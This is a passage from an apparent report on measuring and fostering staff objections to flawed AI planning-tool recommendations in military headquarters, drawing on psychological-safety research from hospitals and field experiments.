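A bigger problem for judging a dissent procedure is that only one of the scale's seven statements is about raising problems, and none mentions a commander or whether anyone acts on what people say. The hospital that Koike and colleagues studied scored about 3.6 out of 5 overall, but it scored lowest on the two statements that are probably closest to objecting, which were about not holding mistakes against people (3.40) and being able to bring up problems (3.43).

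The words "this team" are also ambiguous, since the logistics major might rate the logistics section instead of the commander's briefing. *The Survey Measure of Psychological Safety and Its Association with Mental Health* tested a longer scale on 400 Japanese employees and found that answers about the team leader formed one cluster and answers about peers and the team formed another. A pleasant section could therefore raise a headquarters' score even if staff fear the commander. The simplest fix is to name the setting ("at the commander's planning briefing") and add separate statements about the commander. The results can't then be compared with published ones, but a headquarters mostly needs to compare its results with last year's.

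### Safe, encouraged or resigned

The hospital questionnaire used in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* suits this purpose better. It has 11 statements about climate: three on encouragement, three on resignation, and five on psychological safety, with separate statements for colleagues and supervisors. In another 11 questions, people report how often in the past four weeks they had a safety concern, spoke up, or kept quiet.

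The division of climate into three parts has reasonably good support. Ahn and Kim (2024), in *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire*, confirmed it with 314 nurses. Support was mixed in the Swiss psychiatric hospitals, where one of three measures of fit was unsatisfactory.

The Swiss researchers invited 3,519 staff at six hospitals to complete the questionnaire in autumn 2018, and 817 did. At least once in the previous four weeks, 65 per cent of respondents had been concerned about patient safety, 72 per cent had raised a concern, and a quarter had chosen not to raise one. About 13 per cent had stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented an incident.

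| Average answer | Nurses | Doctors | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had concerns (1 = never, 5 = very often) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Spoke up (same scale) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Kept quiet (same scale) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Discouraged because nothing changes (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Nurses both spoke up and kept quiet the most often, because they spent the most time with patients and had the most concerns. A headquarters should therefore ask staff how often they had concerns as well as how often they kept quiet. If it counted only silences, it might conclude that its logistics section was the most frightened, when that section may just have had the most concerns.

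Nurses and doctors differed more on feeling discouraged because nothing changes than on any other climate statement. Their scores for whether the local culture made it easy to speak up were close (5.3 and 5.6 out of 7), and the difference could be due to chance. Nurses were also more likely to name ineffectiveness as a barrier to speaking up. Trying to make nurses less afraid might therefore have addressed the smaller problem. Encouragement was a separate issue, with staff rating their supervisors 5.7 for being reliable in difficult situations but only 4.3 for encouraging them to speak up.

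The figures give reason for caution about self-reports, because 365 people said they had seen a potentially harmful error in the previous four weeks, but 479 said they had addressed one. Some may have acted on errors that a colleague spotted, and others may have wrongly remembered speaking up. Either way, a headquarters should probably treat its staff's own account of how often they speak up as an upper estimate.

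The response rate was also only 23 per cent. In a staff of 40, that would mean nine completed forms, and nobody could tell whether the other 31 officers were busy, content or frightened. Officers who keep quiet at briefings may well be the ones who don't return questionnaires.

The questionnaire ends with a vignette, a short invented scene that is the same for everyone. In the psychiatric version, the respondent is in a meeting about a patient whose condition is getting worse, and notices that somebody has probably missed a suicide risk assessment. The senior physician doesn't mention it. Managers and other staff rated the danger almost identically, but managers rated their likelihood of speaking up at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the others.

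A headquarters could easily write its own version, in which the AI tool ranks the northern bridge first, the commander praises the plan, and the respondent has an engineer report that contradicts it. Giving half the staff a copy without the praise would show whether the commander's approval changes the answers. But respondents would still only be predicting their own behavior, and Grailey and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to volunteer that they would act in a way that endangers a patient. Officers are presumably also reluctant to write that they would let the tankers cross.

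### Two staffs with the same average

Suppose the eight senior members of a staff rate the statement "I can tell the commander that a plan is wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a united staff, four people answer 3 and four answer 4. In a divided staff, four answer 2 and four answer 5. Both staffs average 3.5, but their commanders have different problems.

An agreement index tells the two apart. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, define it for a single statement as

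agreement = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. If people picked at random among A equally likely options, the expected variance would be (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale and 4 on a seven-point one. An index of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means that the answers were as scattered as random ones.

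In the united staff, every answer is 0.5 from the average. The squared distances add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2, and dividing by 7 (one fewer than the number of people, as is usual for a sample) gives a variance of 0.29. The index is 1 − 0.29/2, or about 0.86. In the divided staff, every answer is 1.5 from the average, so the squared distances add up to 18, the variance is 2.57 and the index is about −0.29.

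Analysts conventionally change negative values to zero, and R Documentation's *James et al., (1984) agreement index for single item measures*, the manual page for a common piece of software, gives the same advice. This is bad advice for an inspector, because a value below zero means that the answers are further apart than random ones would be, usually because the group has split into camps. *The ad Coefficient* cites a warning by Lüdtke and Robitzsch that changing the value to zero can conceal such a split. Simulations in *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001) showed that the change also biases the index upwards, though negligibly when true agreement is high.

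The split might follow rank, with the four 5s coming from the executive officer, the operations officer and two others who see the commander every day, and the four 2s from the more junior heads of logistics, engineering, signals and intelligence. Each group would then agree perfectly within itself, but the average of 3.5 would match neither group's answer. The commander, who mostly talks to the people who answered 5, would have no reason to suspect a problem. With only eight answers, an inspector could see the split in a simple chart without using the index. The index is more useful for comparing twenty headquarters without looking at twenty charts.

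The index can also make a staff look more united than it is. Researchers often use a version that combines several statements, which gives higher values. If the index is 0.5 on each of seven statements, the combined figure is (7 × 0.5) ÷ (7 × 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.88. *The Enactment of Knowledge Sharing* reports an average of 0.965 for Edmondson's scale, which sounds close to unanimity, although team membership accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. An inspector should therefore calculate the index separately for each of the most important statements.

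Agreement may also come from fear. James and colleagues warn that a shared tendency to give the acceptable answer looks the same as real agreement. If all eight officers tick 4 out of fear, the average is 4 and the agreement index is 1, its maximum.

### Afraid of the form

People tend to rate their superiors leniently, and raters who can be identified give more flattering ratings than anonymous ones, according to research that Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014) review in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*. They recommend adjusting the agreement index by assuming that even careless answers would lean towards the favourable end, and so would vary less. Lowering the variance expected from such answers from 2 to 1 reduces the united staff's index from 0.86 to 0.71, but it doesn't reveal what people really think. Nobody knows the right variance for a particular headquarters,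 and Meyer and colleagues note that the person choosing it often has an interest in finding agreement.

It's better to reduce the fear, but a promise of anonymity is hard to keep in a small staff. Suppose a headquarters publishes an average of 3.50 for its twelve section heads and 3.64 for the eleven who belong to the army. The twelve answers add up to 42 and the eleven to 40, so readers can work out that the twelfth section head, the air force liaison officer, answered 2. Written comments are even easier to trace, because only one person is likely to raise a subject such as fuel tankers.

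A common precaution is to publish no results for groups below some minimum size, such as ten, and to check that nobody can work out a small group's answers by subtraction from the totals. This conflicts with the need to look for a split by rank, since in a staff of eight both ranks fall below the minimum. Somebody outside the commander's chain of command could hold the answers and tell the commander only that opinion is sharply divided. Pooling answers from several headquarters would protect people better but couldn't show which commander has the problem.

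Who sees the results matters as much as how they are grouped. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that people rate more leniently when the ratings will feed into administrative decisions than when they are for research. If a poor climate score could keep the commander from being promoted, staff might inflate it out of loyalty, or because they expect the commander to try to find out who gave low ratings. Staff should answer more honestly if an outside team collects the answers and they believe it will use them only to judge the dissent procedure.

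Indirect methods avoid asking anyone for a confession. In a list experiment, half the staff, chosen at random, see three harmless statements, such as having worked past midnight this week, having served overseas and owning a dog. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as having kept quiet about a flaw because of how the commander would react. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the average count is 1.4 with the short list and 1.7 with the long one, about 30 per cent of the staff have kept quiet, and nobody can tell which of them did. (Someone who counts all four gives themselves away, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.)

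This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 20 people in each half and counts that typically vary by about 1, the margin of error on that 30 per cent is roughly 60 percentage points either way, which makes the result useless. With 1,000 in each half, it drops to about 9 points. List experiments therefore suit an army that wants to know how common silence is across its headquarters, but not a brigade.

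Tossing a coin works somewhat better in a small group. Each officer tosses one in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. In a staff of 40, about 20 will say yes because of the coin. If 26 say yes in total, about six of the other 20, or 30 per cent, have kept quiet. The margin of error is still around 30 percentage points, and the method fails if frightened officers say "no" whatever the coin shows.

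### Why more reports can be good news

The alternative to asking people is to count what they do, but it is easy to draw the opposite of the right conclusion from a count of errors or objections. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 study of drug errors in which Edmondson at first made this mistake. She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. Over six months, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. They found rates ranging across the units from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

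The units whose members thought most highly of their nurse manager had the most recorded errors. The correlation between recorded errors and the manager's coaching was 0.74. It became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for how ill the patients were, so the better-led units probably didn't have more recorded errors because they treated sicker patients. Edmondson concluded that these units were more willing to report errors, and perhaps made no more of them.

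Two further checks support this. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79, while for errors that also appeared in the charts it was 0.31 and could have been due to chance. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

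Eight units is a small sample, and the study's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not significant. Edmondson acknowledges that the data can't separate the errors people made from those the investigators detected. So the study is good evidence against ranking units by how many problems they report, but it doesn't prove that the open units were safer.

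The same applies to a dissent procedure. If an AI tool gives one headquarters 20 flawed recommendations and the staff object to 80 per cent of them, the log shows 16 objections. If another headquarters gets 40 and its staff object to 10 per cent, the log shows four. A general who compares the two logs may well think the second headquarters is doing better, even though its staff objected to a much smaller share of the flawed recommendations. To judge a log, the general needs to know roughly how many objections it should contain.

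### What an empty log means

As an invented example, suppose an AI planning tool makes 200 recommendations in a month, of which 8 per cent, or 16, are flawed. If staff notice 60 per cent of the flaws, or 9.6 on average, and object to 30 per cent of those they notice, the log should contain about 2.9 objections.

Staff might still not object to any of the 200 recommendations. The chance that any one recommendation is flawed, and that somebody notices the flaw and speaks up, is 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.0144. The chance that this happens for none of the 200 is (1 − 0.0144)²⁰⁰, or about 6 per cent. If staff speak up about only 5 per cent of the flaws they notice, that chance rises to about 62 per cent.

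| Flaws noticed | Speaks up when noticed | Chances to object | Expected objections | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 9.6 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 9.6 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 62% |

An empty log is therefore about eleven times as likely from a staff that speaks up 5 per cent of the time as from one that does so 30 per cent of the time. An inspector who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 92 per cent confident that the staff is the quieter kind. An inspector who had good reason to be 90 per cent sure that the staff was fairly outspoken should now think it slightly more likely than not that it isn't. A single objection in the log is much weaker evidence, because the chance of exactly one is 30 per cent with the quieter staff and 16 per cent with the more outspoken one.

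The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A staff that notices a tenth of the flaws but speaks up fairly often about those it notices produces the same log as a staff that notices most of them but rarely speaks up. The two need different remedies, but an inspector couldn't tell them apart from the log, no matter how many months of it they read.

The calculation also assumes that flaws occur independently and that staff are equally likely to mention each one. Neither assumption is quite realistic. One wrong load limit can spoil twenty recommendations, and staff are probably least willing to object to the commander's preferred option. If the commander humiliates somebody on the first morning, that can affect every later chance to object. These effects tend to make empty logs more common than the calculated rates in the table, so an inspector should treat an empty log as a reason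 to investigate, not as proof of fear. The table also leaves out mistaken objections to sound recommendations, which an inspector should count separately.

### Planting errors in an exercise

In real planning, nobody knows how many of the tool's recommendations are flawed or how many flaws people noticed. In an exercise, the organizers can set the number of flawed recommendations by planting the flaws themselves, known as seeded errors. For example, they might change the northern bridge's load limit in the tool's output and leave the correct figure in an engineer report that the logistics section already has.

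Direct tests of behaviour are rare even in hospitals. Of the 62 studies that Grailey and colleagues reviewed, 41 asked people to recall their experiences, eight asked them to predict their behaviour, nine measured change after an intervention, and only four observed people in simulations. The suggestions that follow are therefore based on reasoning, and nobody seems to have tested them in a headquarters.

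A seeded error is useful if a competent officer could find it with the material at hand and it would matter if it got through. If it is too obvious, somebody will correct it as a typing mistake, which takes no courage. The organizers should randomly assign some errors to options the commander has already praised and the rest to options the commander hasn't mentioned. If staff object to errors in the unmentioned options but not in the praised ones, they can evidently spot errors and are probably holding back.

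The commander should agree to the test in advance but not know where the planted errors are, because a commander who knows will listen to objections more patiently than usual. The organizers also need a complete list of the errors so that they can remove them all before anyone reuses the plan.

An observer at the briefing can record who speaks but can't see who withheld a concern, as Ahn and Kim note about observing hospital teams. Somebody from outside the chain of command should therefore interview each officer alone after the exercise. The interviewer can show the officer the crossing plan and ask what the officer thought of it at the time, whether anything looked wrong, and whom the officer told. The interviews should take place before the organizers reveal the errors, because once officers know about the load limit, some who had no doubts about it will sincerely remember having them.

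The interview sorts each error into one of four outcomes: nobody noticed it, somebody noticed but told no one, somebody told only a colleague, or somebody told a person who could change the plan. If the major told only a friend in the engineer section about the bridge, the procedure failed even though the major noticed the error.

These interviews also depend on honesty. An officer who noticed an error and kept quiet may claim to have missed it, because overlooking a number can seem less shameful than knowingly letting tankers onto a weak bridge. A comparison group helps to check for this. Suppose similar officers from another unit read the same output alone, with instructions to look for errors, and find 70 per cent of them, while the staff under test say they noticed 15 per cent. Some of the staff probably noticed more errors than they admit, although part of the gap will come from the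 instructions, since people find more errors when they know there are some to find.

The numbers from one exercise are small. Suppose the organizers plant 16 errors and the staff notice ten, five in options the commander had praised and five in options the commander hadn't mentioned. The staff object to three, all in options the commander hadn't mentioned. This suggests deference to the commander, but the same pattern would appear one time in twelve if the staff had picked three of the ten noticed errors at random. Repeating the test or pooling results from several headquarters would make the result more reliable.

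If a staff objects to three of ten noticed errors before a training course and five of ten after it, the rise is encouraging but weak evidence that the course worked. A staff whose true rate of speaking up is still 30 per cent will, by chance, object to five or more of ten noticed errors in about 15 per cent of tests.

A headquarters should repeat the test when something changes that could make the old result wrong. The clearest case is a new commander, followed by the departure of much of the staff and any objection that everyone saw end badly. A new version of the AI tool is also a reason to repeat the test, because its errors may be harder to notice even if the staff are just as willing to speak up. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, which could mean a full exercise every few months, so some repeats may have to be cut to an afternoon with a handful of planted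 errors. If the tests become too frequent or predictable, officers will start hunting for planted errors, and an officer who expects praise for finding one needs much less courage to report it.

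## Changing how commanders respond and how staff speak

Suppose that in the exercise with planted errors, the staff noticed most of the flaws in the AI tool's plans and told their friends about several, but nobody mentioned a flaw in an option the commander had praised. Whoever runs the headquarters can try to change how the commander treats objections, teach the staff to object better, or do both.

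An officer objects if pV + S > qL. The commander has most of the influence over p, the chance that objecting changes the plan, and q, the chance of a penalty. Training can make an objection clearer and less embarrassing to hear, which may shift both a little. In the worked case, the major's expected gain from objecting is 6 and the expected penalty is 8. If better wording cuts q from 0.20 to 0.17, the expected penalty drops to 6.8 and the major still stays silent. If the commander also becomes slightly easier to persuade, so that p rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the expected gain rises to 7 and the major objects. With these invented numbers, the major needs both changes to object.

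### Inviting people to speak

A headquarters can't abolish rank, but the gap in psychological safety between high and low ranks may depend on how leaders behave. In *Making It Safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies. People in higher-status professions felt safer, but the gap was smaller in units with more inclusive leaders, meaning those who invited and appreciated contributions from others. Staff who felt safer also put more into projects to improve care.

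All 23 units were already working on such projects, so they may have had unusually willing leaders. A survey also can't show whether inclusive leaders make people feel safe or whether people who feel safe rate their leaders generously. Hirak, Peng and colleagues (2012), in *Linking leader inclusiveness to work unit performance*, collected data over time at a large hospital and found the same link between inclusiveness and safety. The link was stronger in units that were performing poorly, which is weak evidence that inclusive leadership could help a staff that has just failed an exercise.

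Telling everyone that the door is open may not be enough to invite objections, although many commanders believe it is. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* summarizes two relevant studies of a restaurant chain, published by Detert and Burris in 2007. In one, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts described their general manager's behaviour, how safe they felt and how much they spoke up. In the other, Detert and Burris followed 223 shift managers for ten months. In both, people spoke up more when their manager behaved openly, and feeling safe helped to explain why. Detert and Burris distinguish behaving openly from merely professing openness, as an open-door policy does.

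Detert and Burris also measured transformational leadership, which roughly means inspiring people with a vision. It was associated with people speaking up more in the large survey, but not in the ten-month study once they controlled for how much people had spoken up at the start. They suggest that some of this behaviour feels confining as well as empowering. A commander who has just argued stirringly for the northern bridge has probably made it harder for staff to mention the tankers.

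Leaders' behaviour had modest effects, accounting for an extra 6 per cent of the variation in voice in the survey and 2 per cent in the ten-month study. Detert and Burris think this may be near the low end, because a cook who dislikes the manager can get a job at another restaurant. A major can't do that, so a commander's openness might matter more in a headquarters, though nobody seems to have tested this.

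In the ten-month study, the link between openness and voice was also stronger for shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers. A commander who becomes more open may therefore hear mostly from the officers who were already doing well, and may have to ask the others by name. *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* (Weiss, Morrison and Szyld, 2023) cites a study of mixed medical teams in which nurses needed more explicit reassurance than physicians that the leader wanted to hear from them. "Any questions?" is probably enough for the operations officer, but the logistics officer may need a direct question such as "Logistics, what would stop the fuel getting across?"

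### Asking for criticism and sharing it

Leaders also commonly ask for criticism of themselves. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2021) compared this with telling the team about criticism the leader has already received. Among chief executives, whom they studied first, both habits were associated with greater psychological safety in the top management team, as rated by board members.

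They then ran a field experiment in which they randomly assigned some leaders to ask for feedback and others to share feedback. A year later, sharing had made teams psychologically safer, but asking had not. The chief executives in the first study who asked for criticism did so without prompting. They may be people who take it well, and that could be what made their teams feel safe. Leaders who ask because a researcher told them to may not take it so well.

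Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees two years after the experiment. Beasley's *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* reports that asking for feedback worked at first, but most leaders who asked then became defensive about what they heard or did nothing about it. Leaders who shared criticism of themselves had publicly committed to keep doing so, and their employees began to talk about their own shortcomings in return. The feedback that followed was easier to act on. These leaders also kept their reputation for competence, which many executives fear losing.

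A commander who asks for objections and then ignores them teaches the staff that p in the inequality is close to zero. A commander who asks "What have I missed?" at every briefing but never changes anything might do better not to ask.

A commander could share criticism by saying, "The observers at our last exercise told me I'd settled on a route before the engineers had spoken. If I do that today, stop me." This is better than admitting to being imperfect in general terms, because it tells the staff what to look for and gives them permission to mention it. The wording is only a suggestion, and the experiment did not test leaders who can order people into danger. But a US brigade commander usually holds the post for about two years, so an effect that lasts a year is worth having if the commander starts early.

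### Six weeks of one-to-one meetings

The largest experiment on the subject took place between September and November 2021 at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of the Swiss company Novartis. Fernández Castro (2025), who ran it with Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe, gives the latest full account in *Managing Culture*. They randomly divided 684 teams into three groups and analysed the 544 that had usable surveys from before and after. Those 544 teams had 4,349 employees, who worked mainly in drug development and sales.

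Managers in two of the groups received an email from the company's leadership about psychological safety. It encouraged them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each member of their team over the next six weeks, and they got three reminders. Attached was a single page of advice, which differed between the groups:

- The "needs" page told managers to move away from daily work and towards what mattered to the person in the long run. They were to ask the team member to bring a topic, listen with empathy and ask questions. Topics could include career hopes, relationships in the team or the balance between work and home.
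- The "tasks" page told managers to find out what was getting in the way of the person's best work, such as competing goals, clumsy processes or faulty technology, and to help remove it.

Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

The main outcome was the average of employees' ratings, from 0 to 100, of two statements, "I feel safe sharing feedback with colleagues" and "Different perspectives are valued in my ...". Teams whose managers got the needs page scored 1.7 points higher than the control group afterwards, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. This is 14 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical team from roughly 50th to 44th place out of 100. Teams whose managers got the tasks page scored 0.8 points higher than the control group, which could easily be chance. The two estimates are close enough that the trial doesn't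 clearly show which page was better overall.

The 1.7-point effect is small, but the intervention took little effort. Nobody attended a course, and managers could ignore the emails. In the 144 teams with calendar data, managers who got the needs page increased their meetings with each employee from about 1.4 to about 1.8 a month. According to an earlier account of the trial, the company had asked for one a week.

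The earlier account, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022), also reports a different sample, which may confuse anyone who looks up the trial. It reports that about 1,000 teams with around 7,000 employees were randomized, but its main analyses used only 508 to 517 teams. The 2025 account counts as randomized only the 684 teams that had both an adequate pre-trial survey and personnel records. The two versions therefore appear to describe one experiment with different rules about which teams to include. The estimate for the needs page hardly changed (it was 1.8 points in 2022), but the share of teams missing from the analysis is about a fifth in the 2025 account and nearly half in the 2022 account.

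The effects varied widely with how safe teams had felt at the start. In the third that had felt least safe, the needs page raised scores by 4.9 points and the tasks page had no clear effect. In the middle third, the tasks page raised scores by 2.9 points and the needs page had no clear effect. Neither page helped the safest third, who were already scoring above 90. The needs page also worked better for junior managers (3.1 points) than for senior ones (0.2). Fernández Castro treats these comparisons as exploratory, and with so many subgroups some differences will arise by chance. Even so, they suggest that where staff are afraid to speak up, a commander should get to know them before asking what is wrong with the plan.

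The most important result for dissent is probably that the meetings had no detectable effect on whether employees felt free to speak up. A separate company survey asked employees how far they agreed with "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". The needs page raised agreement by 0.1 points and the tasks page lowered it by 1.2, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Because this survey was about the company, Fernández Castro concludes that the meetings changed how people felt about their team but not about the company as a whole. That is a reasonable reading, but the statement is also the one most like objecting to a commander, so the meetings may have made people more comfortable with their colleagues without making them readier to contradict someone powerful.

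The trial also can't show how long the gains lasted, because Sandoz began spreading the findings to all its teams in January 2022, which ended the comparison with the control group. The average team had also scored 83 out of 100 before the trial, so on the whole these people did not expect punishment.

In a brigade, the executive officer and the section heads would often fill the role of these managers. The executive officer could meet eight section heads for 20 minutes each in under three hours. This is easy enough in barracks but much harder in the field, so the meetings need to happen before the staff deploys.

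### Recognizing people who help

Another experiment by Fernández Castro, with Hoa Ho and Maren Mickeler, came closer to measuring behaviour. A large Ugandan bank let its bankers vote for the colleagues who helped them most, and supervisors' ratings made up a third of the score. In a random half of 78 branches, the most helpful fifth of bankers then received an award at a branch meeting. Bankers in those branches were 21 per cent more likely than those in the other branches to offer their expertise when asked on screen two months later, and 25 per cent more likely after six months. A smaller trial at another bank found an increase of about 13 per cent.

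The researchers also varied who would find out that a banker had volunteered. When nobody would find out, the award made no difference (44 per cent volunteered, against 43 per cent in the other branches). Volunteering rose by 15 per cent when colleagues would find out and by 30 per cent when top management would, so the award seems to have worked through reputation.

This gives a commander some reason to thank objectors in front of the staff, since everyone in the room learns what the commander values. But advising a colleague doesn't challenge anyone, whereas objecting does, and a prize for objecting would probably attract objections made for show. It seems safer to thank the major for checking the engineer report than to give a monthly award for dissent.

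### Who values an objection

Inviting staff to object does little good if the people listening think an objection is a nuisance. Weiss and colleagues tested whether listeners' reactions to an objection depend on how safe they themselves feel. They emailed all 250 physicians and nurses in the emergency department of a large American hospital, and 101 took part. Participants first rated the psychological safety of their own department. They then read about a team treating a man with several injuries from a car crash. A nurse on the team thought they should put in a breathing tube before moving him to radiology. In one version of the story she said so, and in the other she kept it to herself.

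Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the nurse's behaviour had helped the team make the right decision. Weiss and colleagues analysed ratings from 93 participants, after excluding eight who had misjudged whether the nurse spoke up. The nurse's average rating was 5.6 when she spoke up and 4.7 when she didn't.

The difference depended heavily on how safe the reader felt. Among people who felt safer than most in their department (one standard deviation above the average), the regression implies a gap of about two points in favour of speaking. Among people who felt less safe than most, there was almost no gap. Physicians analysed alone showed the same pattern, with a gap of 2.5 points for those who felt safe and none for those who didn't.

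With each extra point of safety that readers felt, they rated the outspoken nurse about 0.3 points higher and the silent nurse about 0.7 points lower. The gap between the two ratings therefore grew mostly because readers who felt safer judged silence more harshly. Readers who felt unsafe neither marked the nurse down for speaking nor gave her credit for it.

The study used an on-screen story and one question about the nurse, in one department. Weiss and colleagues did not assign participants to feel safe or unsafe, so some other difference between participants could explain the result. Answering a questionnaire about safety just beforehand may also have reminded them what they were supposed to value.

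If the result carries over, a commander's reaction to the major depends partly on how the commander's own superiors behave. A brigade commander who is afraid to tell division headquarters that the plan has changed may see no use in learning that the bridge is weak. Courses on listening will do little about that. Division could help by saying that it treats the first plan it hears as provisional, so that the brigade commander could correct it without penalty. It could also ask which objections had changed the plan, so that a commander with none to report would have to explain why.

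### Teaching people to object

For years, hospitals have taught staff to speak up, usually through simulations in which a colleague or an actor makes a mistake and the trainee has a chance to say something. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes two studies that used this method with anaesthetists. The workshops introduced tools for speaking up, and the scenarios gave participants reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) found that participants spoke up better after a workshop, but Raemer and colleagues (2016) found no significant effect.

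Differences in design could explain the conflict. Pian-Smith and colleagues compared trainees' performance before and after the teaching. People tend to do better in a second simulation even without teaching, because they have worked out what it is about. Pian-Smith and colleagues had also told the trainees they would have chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores as a result. Raemer and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with qualified anaesthetists, which controls for the practice effect. Their result is therefore the better guide to what a single workshop does for experienced staff. Trainees may still be easier to teach, since they have had less time to learn to keep quiet.

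Both studies also found that fear of superiors is not the only reason people stay silent. Participants were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who had no power over their careers, than the others. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest that participants did not appreciate the nurse's role. In Raemer and colleagues' study, only a quarter spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. A headquarters that trains its staff to contradict the commander should therefore also include scenarios in which logistics has to correct intelligence, or a colonel has to correct a sergeant who typed the wrong load limit into the AI tool.

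O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 interventions in health care, published between 1999 and 2018, and found mixed results. They concluded that such deeply rooted behaviour is hard to change through education alone, and that few studies measured behaviour objectively. In one that did, O'Connor and colleagues showed newly qualified doctors videos of senior physicians recalling times they had to assert themselves as beginners. The doctors viewed speaking up to seniors more favourably after the training than before, but their behaviour in exercises with people playing patients did not significantly improve.

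Thomas and colleagues had a better result. They taught a range of team behaviours, then watched participants handle a simulated resuscitation. The trained group asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than a control group. This is evidence that training can change what people do, at least in a simulation, as well as what they say they would do. But it doesn't show that anyone contradicted a superior who had already decided.

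Counts of reports are harder to interpret. After a course that Johnson and Kimsey evaluated, 78 per cent of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority, and the number of near misses and serious events that needed a formal investigation fell markedly. After a programme by Shapiro and colleagues, the number of concerns that staff reported about unprofessional behaviour rose over three years. Both teams could present their results as good news, but if staff were becoming more willing to report near misses, Johnson and Kimsey's count might have been expected to rise too. Planted errors avoid this problem because evaluators know how many there are to report.

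Training may work better when leaders support it. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos in which senior staff said that they expected nurses to speak up and would back them. The nurses then discussed what stopped them and wrote action plans. Their scores for speaking up improved, while those of a control group did not. The scores came from surveys and the nurses' own lists of what they had done, which are weaker evidence than direct observation. Still, the study suggests that a commander should open the course in person and preferably say something more specific than a welcome.

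In "forum play", a method from theatre, people act out a difficult scene and try different ways of changing how it ends. Swahnberg and Wijma used it to help hospital staff discuss the abuse of patients. Staff came to see speaking up as their own responsibility and stressed how much bystanders matter. The method might also suit a planning staff in which everyone knows about a problem but waits for someone else to mention it. The officers at a planning briefing could replay the bridge discussion, with the engineer or the transport officer backing up the major.

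Workshops could teach staff to speak directly. Weiss and colleagues cite research in which managers were more likely to endorse people who spoke directly than people who hinted. "Has anyone looked at the weights?" lets the commander say yes and move on. "The bridge can't carry a loaded tanker, according to this morning's engineer report, and I don't think the tool had that report" is harder to misunderstand. It also attributes the problem to a gap in the data, which nobody in the room has to defend. Nobody aboard the *Antietam* gave the captain such a blunt warning. Practising that kind of sentence aloud seems worthwhile, even though the evidence for workshops is mixed.

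Recent work puts more weight on working conditions. In *Reframing workplace safety, wellbeing, and performance among operating room nurses*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) review research published mainly since 2020 and argue that fatigue, interruptions and intimidation all make nurses less likely to raise concerns, and that new technology improves safety only when training and organizational support come with it. Their narrative review doesn't pool results, so it doesn't show how much difference each condition makes. Still, fatigue may also limit how much military staff benefit from rehearsing what to say, for example when a major has been awake for 30 hours.

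### Whether safety makes people careless

Some commanders will worry that staff who feel safe will stop trying. They have some grounds for this, since Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that routine performance declined at higher levels of psychological safety. One plausible reason is that people who expect no consequences take less care over dull work.

Finding flaws in an AI-generated plan is often routine work, even though objecting to the plan is not. Somebody has to compare the load limit in the plan with the one in the engineer report, and do the same for forty other figures. Suppose a staff notices 60 per cent of flaws and mentions 30 per cent of those, so that 18 per cent of all flaws reach the commander. If a safer climate raises the share mentioned to 50 per cent but careless checking lowers the share noticed to 50 per cent, then 25 per cent of flaws reach the commander, which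 is an improvement. If the share noticed falls below 36 per cent, the commander hears about fewer flaws than before.

Eldor and colleagues found that high psychological safety did less harm where team members felt jointly accountable for their work. A commander could therefore hold the major responsible for checking the crossing and reporting any doubts, without penalizing doubts that prove mistaken.

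At least one hospital has tried something similar, holding staff accountable for speaking up about unsafe or unprofessional behaviour. Ginsburg and Bain studied its emergency department, in one of the 14 studies that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed. Staff practised in role plays and attended debriefings, short team meetings and one-to-one meetings. Afterwards, the department had a better teamwork climate than a comparison intensive care unit, though the two had been similar before. The teamwork climate score included questions about speaking up, but the study did not report those separately. So accountability doesn't have to harm teamwork climate, although the study can't show whether it helped.

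There is also evidence that safety improves work that depends on disagreement. Weiss and colleagues describe a 2012 study of student project teams by Bradley and colleagues, in which conflict within the team was associated with better performance only where members felt safe. In a separate study of top management teams, minority dissent led to innovation only where members felt safe. Choosing between three river crossings is closer to this kind of work than to filling in forms. A headquarters does both kinds, so a sensible response to Eldor and colleagues is to monitor the quality of routine checking while the climate improves. The exercises with planted errors already measure that quality.

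### A sequence for one planning cycle

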